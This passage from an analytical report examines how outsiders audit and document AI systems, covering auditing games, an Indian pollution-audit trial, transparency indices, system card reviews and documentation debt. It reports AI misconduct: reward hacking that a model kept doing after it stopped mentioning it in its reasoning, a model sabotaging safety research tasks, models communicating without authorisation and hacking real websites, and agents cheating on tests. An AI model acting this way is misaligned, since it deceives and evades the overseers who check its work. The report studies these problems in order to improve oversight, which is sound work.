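| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Chat and one white-box tool | About 35% of runs |
| Liu and Yang | AI agent | Predictions only | 96% of runs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | AI agent alone | Its own test conversations | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Human with the agent | The agent's reports and conversations | 3 of 3 saboteurs |

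Auditors could find flaws less often in real frontier models than in these experiments. Researchers usually plant a flaw with a short burst of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than gradual development throughout training would. A real auditor also doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide when to stop looking. The game ends when the auditor names the flaw, so the results don't show whether the auditor could persuade a company to delay a launch, or whether the model would become safer.

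### Changing who pays the auditor

The auditors in these games were all trying to find the flaw, but an auditor who depends on the audited company for work may prefer not to find one.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

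Under the old system, factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Most were textile plants, for which the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. They reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but when independent engineers took their own readings, 59% were over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a made-up number would presumably attract the least attention.

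The trial covered 473 factories and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
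- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limits. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest about the factories in the new one, so better auditors signing up for the new system can't explain the result.

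More access can't explain the Gujarat result either, because auditors under both systems could visit the factories and used the same measuring technology. The trial gave them a reason to report the truth, whereas the AI experiments give more access to auditors who already want to find it. A company could give an evaluator every record it holds and still get a flattering report if the evaluator needed another contract from the company.

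The researchers then measured whether harm had fallen, which none of the AI studies did. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed pollution at the factories and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Outsiders reported more of the truth, factories responded, and pollution fell, so this one trial supports all three claims made for outside scrutiny.

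The dirtiest factories made almost all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, probably because the regulator was much harsher on extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories. Honest reports reduced pollution because factories had good reason to fear the consequences, and an AI evaluator's report would probably do less if no regulator or board were ready to act on it.

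The size of the effect is uncertain. A few control factories had extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme ones shrinks the average reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine, since the same factories had records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, a figure based mostly on guesses about the damage pollution does.

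The trial also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when it began. But the changes seem to depend on one another. Auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers if there had been no repeat visits, and a reputation for leniency would still have won them customers without random assignment.

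Some of this would be easy to apply to AI. Companies could pay into a common fund, and someone else could choose the evaluator. AI developers now largely decide which outsiders, including METR, to let in. Random assignment would be harder with only a handful of qualified evaluators, each of whom might need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex settings like financial auditing, where learning a client's books is expensive.

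The repeat visits are much harder to copy in AI audits. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and repeat the reading, but nobody can do that for the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so there would be nothing to compare the auditor's answer with when deciding a bonus for accuracy.

Auditing games offer a partial substitute. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could do this by slipping models with planted flaws into an AI auditor's workload and basing pay partly on how many the auditor finds. This would catch lazy or dishonest auditors, but it would not show whether auditors could recognise a kind of flaw that nobody had thought to plant.

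### Experiments on documentation

A brief search found no experiment on whether better documentation helps readers catch errors in an AI system or make safer decisions about it. The closest studies measured other things.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An employee of the site wrote the cards, which averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The researchers compared these models' downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

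In the second batch, of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2% in both groups. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but with so few models, the difference between the batches could also be due to chance.

Even a clear rise in downloads would not be evidence about safety. People may have chosen more suitable models after reading the cards, or a longer card may just have made a model look more professional.

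*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports that cards which let readers explore a model's behaviour helped participants understand that behaviour and what it meant for their work. Understanding a model better should make its errors easier to notice, but people can feel well informed and still miss them.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take a safety case like the one for the hospital agent, hide a few flaws in the system that would undermine the case's argument, and recruit several dozen outside experts. Some would get a short system card, some the full safety case, and some the safety case with the configuration files and test records. The researchers would count the real flaws and false alarms each group reported, and ask every expert whether the hospital should install the agent. If experts given only the safety case approved the agent more often than those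 given the system card but found no more flaws, the safety case would have made the system look safer without helping them find its flaws.

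## Surveys of what AI developers publish

Nobody seems to have tested whether better documentation helps readers catch errors, so most evidence about documentation comes from people who read what companies publish and record what is missing. Three groups have done this systematically, one for companies, one for AI agents and one for safety policies.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, agents and other products. The index has 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information, such as how much hardware the company used for training or where it got its licensed data. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. About a third of the indicators concern what went into the model,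 and the rest cover the model itself and what happens after release.

The companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

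*Transparency in AI is on the decline*, a Stanford University article by the index's team, reports that the average score has fallen since 2024, when it was 58. But the index's three editions used different methods, so their averages may not be directly comparable.

| Edition | Average | Top score | Companies | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | 10 | Documents already public |
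| 2024 | 58 | 85 | 14 | Reports by the companies, often with new information |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 | 13 | Reports by seven companies, researchers' own searches for six |

The 2025 edition was also the first to change the indicators. It added topics and set stricter criteria for several existing ones, so that a disclosure had to be useful to count (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). A company that published the same information as before could therefore have lost points.

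The group of companies changed too. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored between 14 and 32, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher. Anthropic and Mistral wrote theirs in 2024, but the researchers wrote them in 2025.

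The rise from 37 to 58 has a similar problem. In 2023 the researchers used only information that was already public, but in 2024 companies could release new information in their reports, and did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. These new disclosures are decent evidence that scoring companies can make them disclose more, at least for a year.

Some of the later 17-point drop occurred because a few companies became more secretive, but the drop is a bad estimate of how much more secretive the industry became. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the company published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

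The index is also only partly about safety. A company can gain points for reporting its energy use, which matters for other reasons but won't help anyone find a flaw in a safety argument. IBM's score is more relevant to safety, because IBM was the only company to give outside researchers enough detail to replicate its training data and to let outsiders such as auditors see it. The auditing experiments suggest that this kind of access to training data is among the most useful things a company can provide. But IBM isn't a frontier company, and its 95 points don't show how dangerous its models are.

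The findings about testing matter most here. Companies usually publish many test results for their flagship models, but Wan and colleagues found that they often explained too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has trained on the answers will score too high, and readers who don't know about the overlap can't correct for it.

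Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released model weights and still finished in the bottom half of the ranking. Anyone with enough hardware can examine the insides of these models, but the companies have published little about how they trained them.

### The AI Agent Index

A company may describe its model well but say nothing about the products it builds on that model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. They include chat products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, web browsers that click and fill in forms for the user, and tools that automate office work. For each agent, the index records which of 45 pieces of information were public at the end of 2025.

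Eight of the 45 concerned safety, including risk evaluations, outside testing and known incidents. Across the 30 agents that makes 240 entries, and the researchers found nothing for 135 of them. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the main counts:

- Four agents had system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
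- For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results.
- For 23 agents, the developer disclosed no testing by third parties.

Browser agents had some of the worst gaps, with 64% of the safety information missing, compared with 43% for chat agents. Browser agents also operate with the least human involvement, and they can buy things and access people's accounts.

For these figures, the researchers counted only information about the agent itself, not the model it runs on. Almost all the agents outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an agent could have a blank entry even though its model came with hundreds of pages of test results. Some of those results would apply to the agent too. For example, a model that can't help design a pathogen probably won't gain that ability from being connected to a calendar.

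The rule still seems right for most of the risks that agents add. Even the best system card for the underlying model would not have covered the hospital agent's night script. Staufer similarly argues that an agent's planning, tools and memory produce behaviour that tests of the model alone can miss.

A blank entry usually means that the researchers found nothing public, so the developer may have run the test without publishing the result. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter responded in some form, but only four out of 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers ran no tests themselves, so an agent with eight blanks could in principle be safer than one whose developer published more.

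### Scoring the safety frameworks

A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out how a company will look for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

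Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores are low, but the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so it is fairer to compare companies with current practice in AI. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median.

The gap between the median score and what the best practices combined would earn was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, at 20% against 75%. For analysing and evaluating risk, the figures were 17% and 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, companies have less of an excuse for weak governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

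The worst gap for an outsider checking a safety argument is probably in how companies define risk tolerance, the amount of risk they are willing to accept. An outsider can't show that a company has exceeded its limit if the company never gave one. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them.

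Companies also used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to keep their discretion over steps as serious as pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which would let standards slip across the industry. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without a change log or an explanation, so readers couldn't easily tell whether the changes were justified. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

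The scoring credits a company for making a commitment, regardless of the commitment's quality or whether the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which means a company could raise its score in a week by writing more promises. The scoring is easy to check, however, because they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of their 780 scores. A company that thinks it deserves a higher score can point to any line it believes they misread.

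Which companies appear most transparent depends on the survey. Of the six companies that appeared in every edition of the transparency index, OpenAI came second in 2023 and near the bottom in 2025, yet it made two of the four agents that had their own system cards. SaferAI gave Anthropic's safety framework the highest score, but Anthropic placed in the middle of the transparency index. A company can be open about its tests but secretive about its data, which a single ranking doesn't show.

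### Reading one system card closely

Surveys give a company credit for publishing a system card, but judging the card's quality requires reading it. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, reviewed the card that Anthropic published in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the results. CAISS compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

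Its first complaint is that the card overstates how much outsiders can verify. They can't reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, private evaluation methods, large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to customers. For a while outsiders couldn't test the models at all, because Anthropic had shut them down worldwide to comply with a US export control order.

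Some of these obstacles would be easier to remove than others. Anthropic could publish its testing software, although that might make it easier to train models to pass its tests. If a test costs more than a university can afford, Anthropic can do little except pay for someone else to repeat it.

The second complaint is that the card put bad news under a reassuring headline. AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks by working against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. CAISS considered this the clearest case of the card making the model look better than the evidence showed.

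But CAISS learned all of this from the card. Anthropic had let a government body test the model and then published an unflattering result, which is what advocates of transparency ask for. The dispute is about emphasis, and it's hard to settle without the underlying rates, since a sevenfold rise could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

Emphasis still matters in a document this long. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads the system card for each new frontier model, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he had to skip some things because the card was 319 pages long. If a reader like him skips parts, most customers and officials will probably read only the summary. A checklist would miss this problem, because the card would get full marks for reporting outside tests.

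CAISS also noticed that Anthropic had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. There may be good security reasons for this, but an outside tester who triggered the safeguard without knowing it would underestimate what the model could do.

CAISS found comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and did not single out Anthropic as unusually bad. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. However, it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. Anthropic also corrects its mistakes publicly. Two days after release, and before the CAISS analysis, it added a change log to its *System Card* (2026) that listed mislabelled figures and an error in describing one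 result.

A year earlier, in June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman made a broader charge in an *AI Lab Watch* post titled "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims". That would be a more basic fault than the ones CAISS described, because repeating a test can't fix a conclusion that doesn't follow from its result. A test that outsiders can't repeat may still give a correct result that justifies the company's conclusion.

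It is unclear whether the reports have improved on this point. The transparency index found in December 2025 that companies still explained too little about their methods, and in 2026 CAISS found results that outsiders couldn't reproduce, so the reports were still hard to check. But neither assessed whether the evidence for each claim was good enough. To find out, someone would have to review the 2025 and 2026 reports using the same questions.

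### A training mistake at Google

A single disclosure can be more valuable than many points on an index. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cotra described this kind of accident.

These shortcuts are known as reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. A coding model might, for example, edit a test so that its broken program passes. Models often mention such a plan in their reasoning, which gives anyone monitoring them a chance to notice. If training penalises mentioning the plan, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer hacking or by continuing to hack without mentioning it.

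More than 90 pages in, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during a run, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) pointed out the passage to readers of the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

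A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a big improvement while the model was getting worse. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in hacks, a model that committed 100 hacks at the start would later commit 126 in the same number of tasks.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
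| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |

On these assumptions, silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In the table, the number of hacks the model mentioned fell by only 10%, while hacking-related words fell by 61%. Both measures could be right, for instance if the model still mentioned most hacks but more briefly or in blander terms. Or the 26% may be a poor guide to the number of hacks. An outside expert could ask Google about this discrepancy, but couldn't have noticed it if Google had written only that penalising a model's reasoning is a bad idea.

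Google also did a similar run in which the process that scored the model could no longer see its reasoning. The amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the drop in the first. However, this compares only two runs, and attributing the rise in silent hacking to the penalty would also require knowing how silent hacking changed in the second run.

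An outsider learns that the mistake happened, roughly how much the model's behaviour changed, and why a developer shouldn't be reassured when a model stops talking about cheating. Other companies can use this without knowing anything else about Gemini, and they can test the general lesson by training their own model with and without the penalty.

Outside experts can't test Google's account of its own run. Google described it as small and not part of any production model, which is reassuring if true, but they would need the training records to confirm it. They would also need those records to check how Google decided what counted as a hack and whether similar penalties had slipped into other runs. Access to the finished Gemini 4 Argon wouldn't help, because the figures come from a different model. An embedded assessor who could search the records might answer all of these questions in a few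 days.

A company also cannot disclose the results of tests that don't exist yet. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which bears on whether that reasoning should be trusted. When Google released the model, researchers had not yet built the benchmark that measures this ability, so nobody knew about it and even the most thorough model card would have left it out.

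### Scores and harm

None of these surveys connects a company's score to the harm its systems cause. A high score could just mean that a company has a good documentation team.

Measuring how models behave is possible, within limits. In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google had told the public a good deal about reward hacking two months before, while OpenAI's transparency score had fallen by 14 points in the last index. Two models are too few to show that disclosure makes behaviour worse, but the example shows that openness and good behaviour don't always go together.

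A proper study would compare many developers over several years, using tests that the developers didn't choose. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether publishing more made systems safer, since a company that cares about safety may both publish more and build more carefully. Counting reported incidents instead would probably make the most candid companies look the least safe. Staufer and colleagues found published security incidents or concerns for only five of the 30 agents they studied, and it seems unlikely that the other 25 had none.

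## How documentation falls behind the systems it describes

A system card describes a system at the time of writing. The developer may later swap the model, connect new tools or loosen a filter without updating the card. The gap that builds up between the card and the system is documentation debt.

The name comes from technical debt, a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A team that takes shortcuts ships software sooner, but its later work is slower and more error-prone until someone cleans up. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues applied the idea to systems like the ones they worked on at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They thought taking on debt was often reasonable, and that better documentation was one way to reduce it. They worried more about hidden debt, which "compounds silently".

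Machine learning systems build up technical debt quickly because their parts are hard to separate. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Altering one input or setting can shift how a model uses all the others, so a minor update can invalidate a seemingly unrelated test result. Suppose each update has a 5% chance of making some important statement in the model card false. If nobody revises the card, the chance that it is still right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after ten updates and about 36% after twenty.

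Technical debt slows down the team that took it on, so the team has a reason to fix it, but an outdated public document mostly harms outsiders, and its developer may hardly notice. Even programmers who need the documents tend to neglect them. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) cites a survey of open-source software in which 93% of respondents had come across incomplete or outdated documentation, and 60% of contributors rarely or never worked on it. It also cites a finding that developers remove documentation debt less often and more slowly than other kinds of technical debt.

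### How the debt builds up

Suppose the developer of the hospital agent publishes a system card in January. In March it switches to a newer model, in April it lets the agent send email, and in May it loosens a filter that staff found annoying. Every sentence in the card was true in January, but by June the agent differs from the one that passed the 500 deletion tests.

It seems to be normal for documentation to fall behind the AI systems it describes. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined documents for five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face model cards. They write that major capability updates, training adjustments and safety changes rarely lead to new documentation, and that versioning is "ad hoc or entirely absent". The documents are also hard to compare because they have no common layout. The researchers counted 947 different section names, including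 97 for information about how to use the model.

Their scores measure how complete the documents were at one moment, so the claim about updates is a judgement rather than a count. Their scorecard gives only one point out of 100 for a model's version history, so a developer could get nearly full marks with a card it never revised.

Poor documentation has been blamed on several things, including cost, fear of revealing secrets to rivals, and the way companies divide the work. Engineers concentrate on performance, safety teams on risk, and communications staff on the public message. The information that documentation needs stays in internal wikis and scattered reports.

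Some knowledge about a system is never written down. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), four of the practitioners interviewed had to find experts who could explain a poorly documented dataset. If the expert has left the company, there may be nobody to ask. Another interviewee set up a procedure that required colleagues to describe any new data before storing it, but the team dropped the procedure because it was too burdensome.

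Documentation can also omit something a current team knows but hasn't passed on. Greg Casar, a US congressman, wrote in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that OpenAI had acknowledged such a case in its own report. One of OpenAI's teams saw models communicating without authorisation in late May 2026, but nobody escalated it as significant. Anyone writing the company's safety documents in June could have left it out in good faith.

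Configuration is another weak point. In Sculley and colleagues' experience, a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, and engineers often treat the configuration as an afterthought. Sculley and colleagues also mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

Anthropic also had a configuration failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop the company's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Darth Sahara (2026), in the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, explains that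 one flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

The filters were off for contractors from the start, so the gap between the system and its description did not develop over time. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) defines documentation debt broadly enough to include this case, counting insufficient or missing documents as well as outdated ones. An outsider who read about the filters would have had no reason to suspect the exception. Anthropic eventually disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report.

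The same report revealed a model that outsiders had not known about. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were already using it heavily. The company had no plans to release it, so a rule requiring a document only at release would not have applied. Internal deployment matters because a model that helps write a company's software and run its experiments could do damage there even if no customer ever uses it.

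Safety frameworks change too, and SaferAI found that some companies have weakened theirs without a change log. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), by contrast, includes a section on what had changed in the company's safety policy since the previous report, including two redefined risk thresholds. This section helped Zvi Mowshowitz, who objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new threshold for biological weapons depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and not on other ways it might help. He might still have noticed the change without the section, but he would have had to compare two long documents line by line.

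A document can become outdated even when the system stays the same. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders may find new attacks or build better software around a model, making once-adequate safeguards inadequate.

### Late and missing system cards

The most visible lapses happened in 2025, when several developers released major models before their documents, or without any.

| Date | Developer | What happened |
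|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | Google | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model card about three weeks later |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Released GPT-4.1 without a system card |
| April 2025 | Meta | Released Llama 4 without a technical report |
| July–August 2025 | xAI | Released Grok 4, and a model card about six weeks later |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Corrected the Claude Mythos Preview card the day after its date of issue |
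| August 2026 | Anthropic | Disclosed Model 2, which its staff already used heavily |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Included an outside evaluator's summary in the Claude Mythos 5.1 card |

Google called the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both excuses have a reasonable basis, since a minor update doesn't need a 300-page report. But each developer chose its own label, and people could use the models regardless.

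Publishing some kind of card has since become common. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index that turns these documents into trading cards, covers 28 models from nine developers, including xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek. It gives the month of each model's release but not the date of its card, so it doesn't show whether the cards were on time. It also doesn't show how many other models have no card.

Correcting mistakes publicly is another improvement. Anthropic's changes to the Mythos Preview card on 8 April 2026 included removing a quotation that came from a different model and updating the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside research group, to match the latest version of its report. These entries, like those in the later Fable 5 card, fix errors in the original description but don't record how the system changed after launch. Keeping the debt from growing would require that record.

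Frequent releases help documentation keep up, because each new model usually comes with a new card. Free Systems lists seven Anthropic models from April to September 2026, so a card for the company's newest model was rarely more than two months old. But the contractor flag, the hospital agent's email tool and Model 2 were not public model releases, so no release schedule would have prompted anyone to document them.

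### How old a review is when it appears

A developer keeps building while outsiders review its systems. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered the models the company had on 15 July and was published 30 days later, on 14 August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out 83 days after that, on 5 November, when the evidence was 113 days old.

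METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks double about every 110 days. Over 113 days, they would grow by a factor of about 2.04. If the best models had a ten-hour time horizon on the cut-off date, the trend implies a time horizon of about twenty hours by the time the public could read the review.

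Other METR reviews of Anthropic's reports had shorter delays:

| Report under review | Starting date | Review published | Delay | Growth in time horizon at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 days | 1.5 times |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 days | 1.2 times |
| February risk report, section on automated R&D | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | At least 69 days | At least 1.5 times |
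| August risk report, section on misalignment | 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 97 days | 1.8 times |
| August risk report, section on automated R&D | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 days | 2.0 times |

The starting dates are not quite comparable. For the pilot, Anthropic relied mostly on evidence up to 20 August, and the dates for the August report are also cut-offs for evidence. The two February dates are the dates of the reports themselves, so the evidence behind them was somewhat older.

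A time horizon measures ability, but danger also depends on safeguards and on how a model tends to behave, so the change between July and November does not show that risk doubled. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding monitoring to most other internal uses of AI agents, so an older description would make the company look less careful than it now is. Progress at one company also comes in jumps. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5 on one general measure of capability, though it did much better on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

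Some findings age faster than others. An argument that a model can't do something dangerous may fail as soon as there is a better model. If a reviewer finds a flaw in the company's method for detecting sabotage, the finding stays useful until someone fixes the flaw. A review that is 113 days late can still improve the next report, but it can't affect the decision to start using the models it covers. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and such a warning loses much of its value if the public gets it a doubling later. Anthropic presumably heard it earlier, since it could redact confidential information before publication.

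An outside review can be out of date by the time it appears. Anthropic's February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* appeared on 8 May, a month after Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The review, though careful, did not apply to Anthropic's best model.

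Part of the delay comes from how thorough the reviews are. For the review published in November, METR had a private version of the report and a large amount of other confidential data. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight, and it still appeared 97 days after the cut-off.

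Faster checks are possible. On 1 September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic included it in the model's system card. METR had ten business days of access to the model, results on 212 benchmarks, written answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It called the assessment preliminary, and Anthropic could edit the text. A quick check at release followed by a slower, more independent review would probably be better than either alone.

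Documentation can be updated quickly too. METR received a revised version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 3 March 2026, 20 days after the date of the original, and reviewed both. But Anthropic's policy normally allows up to six months between risk reports. If the evidence in a report is a month old at publication and the next report comes six months later, the public's information is seven months old by the time it is replaced. Over those seven months, time horizons would have grown almost fourfold at METR's rate.

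METR's wider study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had a similar lag. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave outsiders a rare look at internal deployment at these companies. It assessed the period from 16 February to 16 March, but METR published it on 19 May, 64 days after the period ended.

### When AI writes most of the code

So far, the problem has been that developers know things their documents leave out. It would be worse if the developers no longer knew those things themselves.

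Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If reading one engineer's daily code took an hour in 2024, it would now take over 45 hours at the same pace. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it, but they can't be reviewing all of it as closely as they once reviewed their own code.

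This matters for the safety argument as well as for code quality. The table of contents of Anthropic's August report lists reviews of proposed code changes among the measures for blocking harmful actions by its models. If those reviews became more cursory as the volume of changes grew, the safeguard would weaken, but that entry would still be accurate.

Engineers did not fully understand their systems even when people wrote all the code. Sculley and colleagues complained about forgotten experiments and tangled data pipelines in 2015. An engineer who inherits code from a colleague who has left can now ask an AI model what it does and get an answer in seconds. If the answer is right, she may understand an unfamiliar part of the system better than she would have ten years ago.

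There may also be less to understand than the 45-fold increase suggests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not yet believe AI had made its research twice as fast. If 45 times as much code produces less than twice the progress, much of the extra code is probably tests, small tools and experiments that people soon throw away.

There is better evidence that a developer can fail to notice what its models are doing. In his discussion of the August report, Mowshowitz cites evaluations in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. This was a serious failure of understanding, but nothing in his account suggests that AI-written code caused it.

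The figures for code measure how much a company produces, not how well its staff understand it. A company could measure understanding directly by picking parts of its system at random, asking the responsible engineers to predict what a given change would do, and then making the change in a test environment. If the predictions got worse from year to year while the share of AI-written code rose, that would be a good reason to worry. If the company published the results, outsiders would also learn more about how well its staff understand the system than they would from another hundred pages of documentation.

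### Could AI keep the documents up to date?

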